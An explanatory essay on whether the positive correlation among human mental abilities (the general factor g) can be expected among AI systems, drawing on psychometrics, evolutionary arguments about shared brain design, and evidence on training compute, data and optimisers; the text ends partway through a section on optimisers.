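# Why correlations among human mental abilities may not carry over to AI systems

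## What correlates in humans, and why AI arguments rely on it

Across a population, scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic, remembering strings of digits and picturing how a shape looks from behind.

Some arguments about artificial intelligence assume that abilities correlate in machines much as they do in people. They infer that a system that becomes very good at one thing, such as programming or persuading, will become very good at nearly everything. Critics object that the correlation may be peculiar to humans and so may not hold among AI systems. People share one brain design and differ mostly in how well it turned out, whereas engineers build AI systems to different designs and train them on different material. Defenders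 answer that AI systems have common influences of their own, such as the amount of computation used to train them. The dispute depends partly on what the human finding is, which is narrower than the phrase "general intelligence" suggests.

### Spearman's table and the general factor

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared boys at a preparatory school on six measures: their standing in classics, French, English and mathematics, their musical talent, and the smallest difference in pitch they could hear. He calculated the correlation between each pair of measures, a number that runs from 1 (perfect agreement) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (perfect opposition). All fifteen correlations were positive. Surprisingly, musical talent correlated more strongly with mathematics (0.51) than with the ability to hear differences in pitch (0.40).

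| | Classics | French | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | |
| Pitch discrimination | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

A general factor, which psychologists write *g*, is a single dimension that reproduces such a table as closely as possible. Suppose that each boy has one value of *g*, and that his score on a test is that value multiplied by the test's weight, called its loading, plus a remainder unrelated to *g* or to the remainders on other tests. In standard units, the correlation between two tests then equals the product of their loadings. The three correlations among classics, French and mathematics are therefore enough to calculate the three loadings. The square of the loading for classics is 0.83 × 0.70 ÷ 0.67, or 0.87, so the loading is 0.93. The same method gives loadings of 0.89 for French and 0.75 for mathematics.

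Three tests provide only enough correlations to calculate the loadings, with none left to check them. Adding pitch discrimination makes a check possible. Its correlation of 0.66 with classics implies a loading of 0.71, and a single dimension then predicts that pitch will correlate 0.63 with French and 0.53 with mathematics. Spearman observed 0.65 and 0.45, so the prediction is close for French but noticeably off for mathematics. Modern software estimates loadings for dozens of tests at once, choosing those that leave the smallest overall error.

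Spearman concluded that all these activities draw on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", but he did not discuss its nature in his paper. A single factor proved too few to explain the correlations in larger collections of tests, where verbal tests cluster together, as do spatial ones. Psychologists now usually place *g* at the top of a hierarchy, above several broad abilities.

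The square of a test's loading on the general factor is the share of the test's variance (the spread of scores between people) associated with that factor. Across intelligence tests that share is typically 40 to 60 percent, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. Some of the range comes from the choice of method. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* used four short tests from a large British health study, and the correlations between them ran from 0.30 to 0.41. The first principal component, a weighted sum of the scores chosen to capture as much of their total variance as possible, accounted for 55 percent of that variance. A general factor, which counts only the variance that the tests share, accounted for 40 percent. With either method, much of the difference between people on a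 given test is unrelated to the general factor.

### What "general intelligence" can mean

"General intelligence" can mean three different things. It can mean a statistical dimension on which people differ, as in the loadings above. Many writers use it for a cause of those differences, some property of the brain, such as its speed or its working memory, that raises or lowers all the scores together. In ordinary speech, and in most talk of "artificial general intelligence", it means the ability to learn new things and solve unfamiliar problems, which every healthy adult has.

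Psychologists themselves have confused the summary with the universal ability. In 2004 Satoshi Kanazawa proposed that *g* evolved as a mental mechanism for dealing with novelty, such as a flood that cut our ancestors off from their band. Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, replied that this is a category mistake. They compared *g* with birth weight. Differences in birth weight may help to cause differences in health, athletic ability and survival, and a statistician could infer them from those effects even if nobody had ever weighed a baby. But that would not show that babies contain a birth-weight mechanism. In the same way, people can have different levels of *g* without containing a *g* mechanism. Arthur Jensen, the leading modern defender of *g*, also held that it exists only in comparisons between people. Borsboom and Dolan quote his remark that *g* "could never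 have been discovered with N = 1". The two meanings belong to different research traditions. Penke, Borsboom and colleagues, also writing against Kanazawa, observed that evolutionary psychologists study what all humans have in common, while differential psychologists study how they vary.

An IQ score places a person within a human population, so assigning a superintelligence an IQ of several hundred places it in a distribution to which it does not belong. A single AI system might be able to solve problems of every kind and still have no *g*, because *g* describes how abilities vary together across a population. A population of AI systems could have a general factor, but researchers would have to measure the systems' abilities to find out.

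### A correlation describes a population

Two things can correlate only if both vary. Every healthy child learns a language, so in an ordinary sample of people, having language correlates with nothing, however much human thought depends on it. The speed at which children learn it does vary, and can correlate with other things. The same is true of the other mental abilities that all people share. We therefore can't learn from human correlations what happens to a mind when one of these abilities is missing. Software can lack them. A chess engine, for example, has no language but plays chess better than any person.

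Even where things do vary, the size of the correlation depends on who is in the sample. Spearman knew of comparable figures from Columbia University that were lower and less orderly than his own. He attributed this to the students' specialising in particular groups of subjects, and thought the natural correlations were better measured in a school where everyone studies every subject. Sixty years later J. P. Guilford reported that as many as a quarter of the correlations between diverse intelligence tests were indistinguishable from zero. His subjects were mostly university students, who differ less in general ability than the public does. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a pseudonymous essay from 2013, recounts that the zero and negative correlations disappeared when a later researcher corrected for that narrow range. The correction is legitimate for estimating correlations in the whole human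 population. Both cases show how much a correlation can shrink when the members of a group differ less in general ability or more in what they have practised.

Differences between people are also a poor guide to changes within one person. *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor* illustrates this with typing. Good typists are both fast and accurate, so faster typists tend to make fewer errors, but any one typist who speeds up will make more. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* tested healthy young adults from day to day and found a weaker general factor within persons than between them. A person's good day on one task was little help in predicting their results on other tasks, unless the researchers already knew that person's own pattern. These daily changes are small compared with the changes people expect in AI, so the study cannot settle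 much about machines. But the positive manifold is a finding about differences between people at one time, and it does not measure whether capacities rise together over time, as some predict they will when an AI system improves.

### Where arguments about AI use the finding

The best-known argument of this kind goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual tasks would also be better at designing machines. It could design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion." In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single thing. His version starts with a capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as skill at programming AI systems. If only that capacity grew, the result would be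 systems ever better at programming AI systems, which few people would have reason to care about. People care because of other capacities, such as the ability to do science, make weapons, take over the world or bring peace to it. Most of these cannot be used to increase themselves, so they will grow only if they increase along with the capacity that can.

Arguments about AI rely on the human evidence here, often implicitly. People who are good at programming tend to be good at other intellectual work, and it is natural to expect the same of a machine. Chalmers warned that it is "far from trivial" that a measure correlated with various capacities in humans will also correlate with them in artificial systems. He thought the link more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. He guessed that enough capacities would correlate to make an intelligence explosion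 interesting, and he gave a formal version of the argument that doesn't require all the correlations found in humans.

### Shalizi's attack on *g* and the reply

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the sceptics Chalmers cited, doubts that the human general factor is evidence of anything beyond the correlations themselves. Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, points out that if a set of variables all correlate positively, factor analysis must, as a matter of algebra, produce a leading factor on which they all load positively. In Shalizi's example of car models, the leading factor rises with price, weight, length, horsepower and nearly everything else except fuel economy. It essentially measures how big a car is, and nobody supposes that size is a hidden cause of these features.

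On this view, it is not impressive either that one factor describes a large share of the variance. Shalizi randomly generated positive correlations among five imaginary tests a thousand times, and the leading factor described 47 percent of the variance on average. Real tests yield about the same share, but the comparison somewhat overstates how well random correlations match real ones, since the share fell to 43 percent with six tests and real batteries often have eleven or more.

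Shalizi's more telling demonstration adapts a model that Godfrey Thomson devised in the 1910s as a rival to Spearman's. He simulated 1,000 people, each with 2,766 statistically independent abilities, and made up eleven tests. Each test drew on a random selection from a shared pool of 500 abilities, plus some that no other test used, and a person's score was the sum of their abilities on that test. Only three abilities entered into all eleven tests. Factor analysis still found a general factor that accounted for 48 percent of the variance (the average over a thousand repetitions was 29 percent), and by a standard statistical check, one factor was sufficient. The scores correlated because the tests drew on overlapping sets of abilities; the simulation contained no common cause. Shalizi did not offer this as a theory of the mind, and he pointed out that the model fits a single factor too well,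 since real intelligence tests fail the same check.

Shalizi also argued that psychologists accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with the old ones, so they created the positive manifold themselves. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a reply to Shalizi, accepts his algebra but disputes this historical claim, with considerable success. The 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery was meant to measure nine separate abilities, and its developers regarded *g* as a statistical artefact, yet the correlations among its 29 subtests were all positive, from 0.05 to 0.73. The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget invented his tasks to study the stages all children pass through and had no interest in ranking them. When other researchers gave 27 such tasks to 150 children, a strong general factor appeared, and it agreed closely with the children's results on a standard IQ test. (The sample included extra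 children with mild intellectual disabilities, which inflates correlations.) In a study of twins in Minnesota, the same people took 42 tests from three unrelated batteries, and all 861 correlations were positive, a result no test-maker could have arranged.

Journal studies contradict the charge that psychologists manufactured the general tendency of mental abilities to correlate positively. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, extracted a general factor from each of the three Minnesota batteries and found that the three factors were completely correlated. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the result with five batteries. Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues (2013), in *Are the general factors from different child and adolescent intelligence tests the same?*, found slightly lower correlations between the general factors of children's tests, from 0.89 to above 0.95. The general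 tendency is real, but "all positive" is a little too strong as a description of every data set. According to *g versus c*, an archive of hundreds of published correlation tables contains many low, zero and even negative entries.

Shalizi's warning about causes still holds. The reply treats the agreement between batteries as evidence against Thomson's kind of model, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Two broad batteries that draw at random on the same pool of abilities will each add up most of the pool, so they will rank people in nearly the same order whether or not a common cause exists. Conway and colleagues report that, on statistical grounds alone, a single general ability and a set of overlapping processes explain the positive manifold equally well. Their own theory proposes overlapping processes, and in *The evolution of fluid intelligence meets formative g*, Kovacs and Conway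 (2017) describe the general factor as a common consequence of the correlations, whereas Spearman's followers see it as their common cause. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a review that treats *g* as a serious measure, acknowledges that its cause is still unknown.

Whether the correlation carries over to AI depends largely on why it occurs in humans. If a single property of brains raises every score, the correlation should carry over to machines that differ from one another in a comparable property. If human scores correlate because the methods people use for different tests overlap, machines that do the same tasks by other methods could show quite a different pattern.

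## The case that the correlation belongs to a shared human design

Critics who doubt that the human correlation carries over to AI systems can state their case in five premises. In these premises, a general parameter is a quantity that affects many capacities at once, and allocation is how a system divides its resources, data or structure among its capacities.

1. Nearly everyone inherits the same complex brain design, so people differ mainly in how well the parts work and seldom in which parts they have.
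2. Some of the quantities in which people differ are general parameters.
3. Human test scores correlate because people differ in general parameters, while allocation stays much the same from one brain to the next.
4. AI systems differ in design, training data and allocation as well as in general parameters.
5. Differences in design and allocation can raise one capacity while leaving another unchanged or lowering it.

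Conclusion: the correlation among human capacities is not a good reason to expect a similar correlation among AI systems.

The conclusion concerns only the human evidence. Capacities might still correlate among AI systems for reasons of their own.

### Why evolution gives people one design

In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990), the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides set out to explain how people everywhere can have recognisably the same kind of mind when each person has a unique set of genes. Their argument concerns complex adaptations, such as the eye or the womb, which need many genes and work only if the parts fit together. A car engine still runs with a part that works slightly better or worse than usual, but a radically different part will stop it unless other parts change to match. Engineers who redesign a car or a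 computer make all the matching changes at once. Random mutation almost never does, so natural selection has to proceed by small changes to a design that already works.

Sexual reproduction makes this constraint stricter, because each child receives a random half of each parent's genes. Suppose some people had a hundred genes for one design of visual memory, and others had a hundred genes for a different design. If the two groups had children together, their descendants would inherit a mix of the two sets, and few would have a working version of either design. A complex design can survive this mixing only if nearly everyone has the genes for all of it.

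In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) considers an adaptation that needs six genes, each carried by one person in ten. If people inherit the genes independently, only one person in a million has all six. Selection can hardly favour any of them, since someone who carries one gene has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying the other five. Once five of the genes are nearly universal, however, the sixth benefits almost everybody who gets it. Complex designs therefore accumulate gene by gene, with each gene becoming common before selection strongly favours the next. Members of a species can still differ in minor traits, as birds do in the smoothness of their feathers, but they share complex ones such as wings. Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein must have had very nearly the same brain design as a village idiot.

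Virtually everyone has a stomach, but stomachs vary in size, shape and acidity. Tooby and Cosmides expected shared mental mechanisms to vary in the same way, being faster or more sensitive in some people than in others. They attributed much of the genetic variation to parasites, which adapt to the proteins of one host and then do less well in a host whose proteins differ. Such differences can hinder parasites while having little effect on how the host functions, just as houses built to the same plan in wood, brick and stone are much the same to their occupants, even though termites can eat only the wooden one.

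Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that selection can maintain alternative designs within a species. In the cuttlefish *Sepia apama*, some males compete openly for mates while others disguise themselves as females. Such alternatives can persist if each does better when it is rare. Tooby and Cosmides had allowed for such cases. Every member of the species can carry the genes for all the alternatives, and a switch determines which set becomes active. In humans, a gene on the Y chromosome switches development between female and male. In alligators the switch is the temperature of the egg, and in ants diet determines whether a female becomes a worker or a queen. Tooby and Cosmides knew of no human types with comparable bodily differences apart from the sexes and the stages of life.

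Another reader pointed out that a gene can spread while the partner gene it depends on is still uncommon. If one person in five has the partner, the gene's average advantage is a fifth of its full size, which may be enough for it to spread. This is a fair correction to Yudkowsky's statement that complex adaptations are "necessarily universal", but it matters much less for elaborate machinery, because a gene that needs five such partners has on average only 1/3,125 of its full advantage.

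Single genes can also vary without any of these difficulties, and a mutation can disable a part that most people have. One commenter mentioned face blindness, which may affect 2 percent of people, many of whom learn to hide it. If such selective deficits were common across all mental abilities, human test scores would correlate less than they do. The biological premise is therefore a strong tendency with exceptions, which is enough to support the objection.

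### From shared design to general parameters

A shared design does not by itself make abilities correlate. Shoe size and stomach acidity both vary among people, who share a design, and there is no obvious reason for them to rise together. Tooby and Cosmides compared human genetic variation to the effect of 10,000 microscopic lesions, and a few larger ones, scattered at random through each of a set of identical brains. If each lesion damaged a single capacity and everyone had the same number, people would have different strengths and weaknesses, but those who did well on one test would be no more likely to do well on another. For scores to correlate positively, some people must have more damage than others, or each lesion must affect many capacities.

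The two authors thought that the mind consists largely of specialised mechanisms, and that a mind with only general-purpose procedures could not have evolved. They were not trying to explain the general factor, and their view makes the positive manifold, if anything, more surprising. The second and third premises therefore have to explain it.

*Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) applies scaling laws from machine learning to human differences in IQ. These laws describe how a neural network's performance improves, slowly but regularly, as engineers enlarge the network or its training data. Human brains vary in size by less than a factor of two, a difference that would have little effect on an artificial network. People's IQs differ widely, whereas they would be nearly the same if people differed only as larger and smaller networks do.

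One reply to the post explained the discrepancy by comparing people to training runs. Researchers who measure a scaling law train the same model at several sizes and hold everything else fixed. A human population is more like a series of runs with slightly randomised hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that engineers choose before training. The hardware varies too. Some chips do much less computation with the same electricity, and others multiply numbers wrongly, each in its own way. Occasionally, random noise has replaced a whole layer of the network. Size would still matter, but its effect would be hard to see from one run to the next because so much else would vary. The effect is easier to see between species, because averaging cancels out much of the individual variation.

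This comparison suggests how a shared design could produce a general factor. A poor learning rate impairs everything a network learns, and a faulty chip can spoil any computation it handles. If people differ in comparable ways, such as in their mutational load (the harmful genetic variants each person carries) or the insulation of their nerve fibres, their abilities can correlate even if each depends on its own specialised mechanism. Kyle Walsh, a geneticist and neuroscientist, similarly suggested that human brains run extremely similar models and differ in how well their neurons perform, or in how much they can quickly retrieve from storage. But Walsh said he was speaking at the edge of his expertise, and the training-run comparison is only an analogy. Identifying the cause of the human correlation requires evidence from genetics and neuroscience.

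Allocation varies among people as well. Another commenter described an eight-year-old who interrupted a dinner conversation about paint colours to announce a discovery about exponentiation. A child like that gives their brain very different training data from one who spends the day watching other people. Human scores correlate positively despite these differences in interest, so the differences must be too small to cancel out whatever pushes the scores together. The objection therefore holds only if allocation varies more among AI systems than among people.

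The analogy also limits what the objection can establish, because its imagined training runs all use the same AI model. If a company did train one model many times on chips of uneven quality, the resulting copies would probably show a positive manifold. The important difference is therefore whether a population has one design or many, and some populations of AI systems may have one, as humans do.

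### Systems that lack whole abilities

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) that "intelligence" is a coherent enough concept to apply to machines as well as people. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Keenan Richardson replied in *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* (2023) that humans have a general factor largely because they have nearly the same equipment, such as vision, memory, language and control of their limbs. An AI system may lack any of these, so asking whether GPT-3, a 2020 language model, is smarter than a self-driving car has no good answer.

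Alexander had cited the strong correlation (0.72) between the verbal and mathematical sections of the SAT, an American college entrance test. Richardson answered that both sections require reasoning about questions posed in language, so they are a poor guide to tasks that differ more. He imagined a "football quotient" based on a written test and a practical test on the pitch. Among American adults, the two scores would probably correlate moderately, since people who play tend to learn the rules. GPT-4, the leading language model of the time, might score in the top 1 percent on the written test but would score zero on the practical one, and a trained monkey could do the reverse.

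The correlation between tasks depends heavily on which systems are included. If a chess engine, a self-driving car and a translation program each score 1 on their own task and 0 on the other two, the correlation between any two tasks is −0.5. Adding a system that scores 1 on all three tasks raises the correlation to 0, and adding another that scores 0 on all three raises it to 0.17, even though the tasks are the same. The critics are right that a population of specialised systems can reverse the human pattern, but adding a few systems that are good or bad at everything can restore it.

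One of Richardson's readers thought he had looked for the cause of the human correlation at the wrong level. Every region of a person's brain uses basically the same design of neuron, and that design varies somewhat from person to person. If each region had neurons of a different design, the reader would have found a strong general factor much more surprising, even in people whose brains had the same overall layout. On this account, the shared layout enables everyone to attempt the tests, and differences between people's neurons make scores on different tests rise and fall together. The account keeps the objection's shared design and adds the general parameter that the objection needs.

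Some of Richardson's other examples are now out of date. He expected that GPT-4 could pass a bar exam but could not represent a client over several meetings, because it had no long-term memory. Voyager, an AI agent that played the video game Minecraft, could mine diamonds but could not build a house, because its vision was too poor. Leading models now take in images and sound, work for hours as agents and can keep notes between sessions. The same reader had doubted in 2023 that such gaps would last, because most of the impressive progress was coming from larger models and more training data.

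Richardson accepted that intelligence is a useful concept for comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4, which belong to the same model family but differ greatly in scale. His contrast is strongest for systems built for different purposes and much weaker for successive general-purpose models, which are the main subject of arguments about superintelligence.

### How pigeons differ and how they fly

Even a full explanation of the human correlation would not show an engineer what gives people their wide range of abilities. In the encyclopedia entry *General intelligence*, Yudkowsky makes this point with an analogy to pigeons. Someone who wants to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay in the air. It would be odd to ask instead whether a central "Fly-Q" can be inferred from the speeds and turning circles of individual pigeons. All the pigeons can fly, and the differences between them may reflect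 age, health or missing feathers without explaining how wings produce lift.

The analogy supports the critics' view of the human general factor, but Yudkowsky does not share their doubts about machines. He thinks a comparison between species provides much better evidence of general intelligence than *g* does. Humans have brains about three times as large as those of chimpanzees and can learn a far wider range of things, including how to land probes on Mars and prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Yudkowsky infers that tasks which look quite different require much of the same underlying mental work, so improving the machinery for that work helps with all of them. He allows that *g* is some evidence for this too, since without general intelligence there would probably be no IQ.

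Comparing humans with chimpanzees avoids the problem that all humans share one design. But with only two species, any two things that humans do better will appear to go together, whatever their causes. Humans and chimpanzees also differ in language and in the culture they inherit, which help with both building rockets and proving theorems. The two species are close relatives with similar brains, so comparing them gives only limited guidance about machines with quite different designs.

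### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel object to any single scale of intelligence. They reject the "linear model", in which AI climbs from narrow systems through human level to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Because there are a great many goals and environments and no uniquely correct way to weight them, one reasonable formula might rank an AI system above a person and another reasonable one might rank it below.

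Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that people don't expect, and may show great insight into a subject while making errors that few humans would make. They expect this of AI because it has a different architecture and did not evolve to meet the needs that animals share. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, for instance, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this shows human-level intelligence. They write that success on such puzzles correlates, at best, with one kind of cognitive capacity "in one species".

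The same reasoning counts against dismissing AI because of its odd mistakes. Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by altering it in ways that no person would notice. In a 2019 experiment that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, classifiers that made such mistakes were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Critics have taken these mistakes as proof that the software understands nothing, but nobody concludes from optical illusions that people lack general intelligence.

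The argument about weights does not show that capacities are uncorrelated among AI systems. If systems that were better at one task were nearly always better at the others, almost any choice of weights would rank them in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. They also cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in humans, a view that is hard to reconcile with the positive manifold. They don't need this claim, and their contrast between people and machines is clearer without it.

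*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) observes that, under some definitions of intelligence, an AI system can be radically non-human and still be better or worse than humans at particular capacities, such as planning or learning. The AI systems in a population could also all differ from humans in the same way. If every system were excellent at algebra and poor at folding laundry, but those better at algebra were also better at folding laundry, the systems would have very uneven abilities compared with a human and would still have a general factor.

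### The order in which AI abilities arrived

Some sceptics argued in 2023 that the history of AI rules out anything like an IQ for machines. People once regarded chess and logic, and later art and language, as the height of intelligence. Machines became good at all of these while still failing at things that people find easy. The sceptics reasoned that if there were a general factor, researchers should have been able to predict which abilities would come next. A "dog-level" AI, for example, would follow simple orders but not talk or produce pictures. Instead, the developers of GPT-2 and GPT-3 were often surprised by what their models could do. The models of 2023 wrote fluent essays but miscounted the letter *i* in "inconspicuous", and image generators produced nearly photographic people with too many fingers.

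Several readers replied that abilities can correlate even if they don't appear in a predictable order. The order depends on how hard each task is for machines in general, while a correlation depends on whether the systems that do better on one task also do better on another. Making a test harder by the same number of marks for everyone doesn't change its correlations with other tests. The surprises with GPT-3 may favour a general factor, since many abilities appeared together while the developers were working on something else. GPT-4 then improved on a wide range of tasks at once. The sceptics also pointed out that nobody had an agreed IQ test for AI, but a general factor could exist before anyone knew how to measure it.

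They were right about the narrower claim that the human order of difficulty does not carry over. You can assume that a person who passes a bar exam can follow simple instructions, but in 2023 you could not safely assume this of a language model. Even if AI capacities do tend to rise together, anyone who infers from one impressive result that an AI system already has every ability people find easier is relying on a human pattern.

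Current models count letters and draw hands far more reliably than earlier ones did, and one critic of lists of AI failures recalled that a much better model came out the day after one such list. This improvement shows that the failures were not permanent limits of the technology. It is weaker evidence that abilities correlate, because developers may have trained their models to avoid the mistakes that people publicised.

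The sceptics had a practical reason for denying that AI has an IQ. They feared that people would delay regulating AI because they expected it to pass through visible levels and give plenty of warning before it became dangerous. One reader replied that a strong general factor would mean less warning. If dangerous capacities rise together, a system is less likely to show one of them, such as skill at breaking into computers, well before it has the rest.

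## The case that AI systems share general parameters too

Someone who expects AI capacities to rise together can accept most of the shared-design argument, because AI systems differ in general parameters as well as design. If these parameters vary enough, capacities will correlate across AI systems for reasons unrelated to human brains.

### Strength and intelligence

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, Scott Alexander begins his defence of the word "intelligence" by discussing strength. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother implies many smaller claims, such as that Tyson could lift heavier weights, win a boxing match and grip harder. One word can cover them all because these abilities correlate so closely that the claims are probably all true or all false. The word is less useful for comparing Tyson with Arnold Schwarzenegger,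 since one might win at boxing and the other at lifting. If arm strength didn't correlate with grip strength, and neither helped anyone win a fight, people could reasonably stop using the word.

Arm and leg strength correlate because the muscles are alike and share a body. Age damages the cells of every muscle, testosterone makes them all grow, and bodybuilders exercise them all. Alexander lists similar influences on the mind, including schooling, childhood nutrition, exposure to lead and the insulation of nerve fibres. He doesn't claim the resulting correlations are perfect. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test. That puts someone selected only for his chess ability in the top 1 percent, though many people would expect a higher score from the best chess player alive.

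Alexander notes that the grip strength of people's two hands correlates at 0.76, only slightly more than the two sections of the SAT do. But two hands are very alike, so Richardson's objection about the SAT can be raised here too. The analogy also depends on everyone having the same kind of body, since a forklift can lift more than any weightlifter but cannot box.

For machines, Alexander relies on what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that simpler systems with more computation and data keep outperforming AI with understanding programmed in by hand. Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of speech recognition, joked that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. Alexander describes both brains and modern AI systems as blobs of neural network, arranged well enough to learn a wide variety of things. He argues that a bigger blob, a better arrangement or more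 training data will improve performance on many tasks at once, which is why GPT-4 is better than GPT-2 at both halves of the SAT. He allows for exceptions, since humans are not better than chimpanzees at everything either.

One reader who replied to *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* traced the human general factor to the design of neurons, and pointed out that *g* correlates even with reaction speed and accuracy with a gun. The reader suspected that the amount of computation and the efficiency of software such as PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, have a similar effect in AI. More efficient software gets more training out of the same chips, which benefits every capacity that the training exercises. The reader agreed with Richardson that AI has no general factor apart from computation, but considered computation a huge exception.

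In a later essay, *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* (2025), Alexander considered why a larger network should be better at so many different things. He preferred an explanation based on crowding to the idea that extra neurons simply store more patterns, because someone who practises thousands of visual puzzles will have stored more of those patterns than a genius who has seen only a few, and the genius will still do better. A network has more concepts to store than neurons to store them in, so each neuron takes part in several concepts, which interfere with one another. A friend suggested that in too small a network, a pattern learned for one problem also constrains how the network solves another, so that improving at the first makes it worse at the second. Extra neurons would ease such conflicts throughout the network. Alexander offered this only as the best answer he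 could think of. If it is right, size acts as a general parameter by reducing the trade-offs between capacities.

### Training compute

In 2017, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, listed what matters in building AI. As he recalled it in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), the list had seven entries: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that works at any scale, and two entries about numerical stability. Every entry describes the training run as a whole rather than a particular capacity.

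Computing power, or compute, is the clearest example of a general parameter that AI systems share. A developer with more compute can train a larger network on more text. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, and the right prediction may depend on grammar, arithmetic, chemistry or a character's motives. A model that predicts better across all kinds of text has therefore usually improved at many things. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reviews evidence that scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI) follow S-shaped curves when plotted against the logarithm of training compute. As compute grows, a score barely moves while the test is too hard, then climbs quickly, then levels off near full marks.

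Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted such curves to about 7,000 versions of language models on six benchmarks. They wanted to know what a developer can attain with a given amount of compute, so they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed. Their curve for each benchmark is

score = *y*₀ + *L* × σ(*a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*),

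where *C* is the number of calculations in training and σ is the S-shaped function, which rises from 0 to 1. The constants *y*₀, *L*, *a* and *b* differ from one benchmark to another, but *C* is the same for all six. Raising *C* therefore raises every score whose *b* is above zero, by an amount that depends on where the model already is on that curve. At 10²⁴ calculations, the attainable score was 83 percent for following instructions and 54 percent for difficult mathematics.

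The fitted curves could not slope downwards, so their shape alone doesn't prove that compute helps with everything. The principal components that Zhang and colleagues derived from the six scores are more informative. Three components captured about 95 percent of the variance, and only the first clearly rose with compute. Compute seems to move models mainly along one dimension, while their other differences seem to have other causes.

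These observations come from models that many developers built in different ways. A developer with more compute may also have better data and more experienced engineers, so the effect of compute is hard to isolate. This may not matter much for the question of correlation, however. If wealthy developers have more of everything, their models will tend to be better at everything, just as human test scores correlate partly because the same children often have both good schools and good nutrition.

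Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of compute. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) trained ten variants of small language models with a series of compute budgets. Scores on eight of eleven benchmarks rose with compute by well more than the margin of error. Scores on a ninth also rose, but it had only 100 questions, too few for a precise score. The smallest budget was 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁴ that Zhang and colleagues used as an example. Human brains differ in size by less than a factor of two, according to *Scaling laws vs individual differences*. Compute can therefore explain far more of the variation among AI systems than brain size explains among people.

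Better methods have a similar effect to extra compute because they let a developer reach the same level of capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of general capability falls about tenfold a year. Its individual estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and it described the method as quite unreliable. It also noted that GPT-5 used roughly a fifth of the training compute of Grok 4, released a month earlier, and performed about as well.

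### Data

More training data improves many capacities only if the data is broad, so the quantity of data is a general parameter only within the range the data covers. Amodei recalled that GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI, learned from a narrow body of literary text, and that getting better at such text did little for other tasks. Broad improvement began with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. He sees the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Developers began with mathematics contests, moved on to programming and are now adding many other tasks.

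The quality of training text can also affect many capacities, since garbled or empty text teaches a model little about anything. *TBDFiltering* (2026) tested this by training models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the web, either sampled at random or selected for quality by a filter. The models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight common tasks. However, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that this advantage disappears with enough compute. Large models that trained for long enough did best with no filter, and even benefited from text that seemed low-quality.

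Filtering training data for quality also changes how much of it covers each subject. If a filter favours pages that resemble textbooks, the model will train on more science and less casual conversation. A developer who filters this way may therefore raise some of the model's capacities and lower others.

### The optimiser

An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that training changes, after each batch of examples. Since it adjusts the whole network, a better one should help with whatever the network is learning. Many developers have long used one called AdamW, and a newer one, Muon, is now a strong rival. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) trained models of 1.2 billion weights with each, then gave them further training on example answers. These were the scores, in percent, of the models that had the most initial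 training data and used the same optimiser throughout:

| Test | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27.8 | 33.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 18.3 | 23.4 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 27.0 | 36.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 27.5 | 32.4 |

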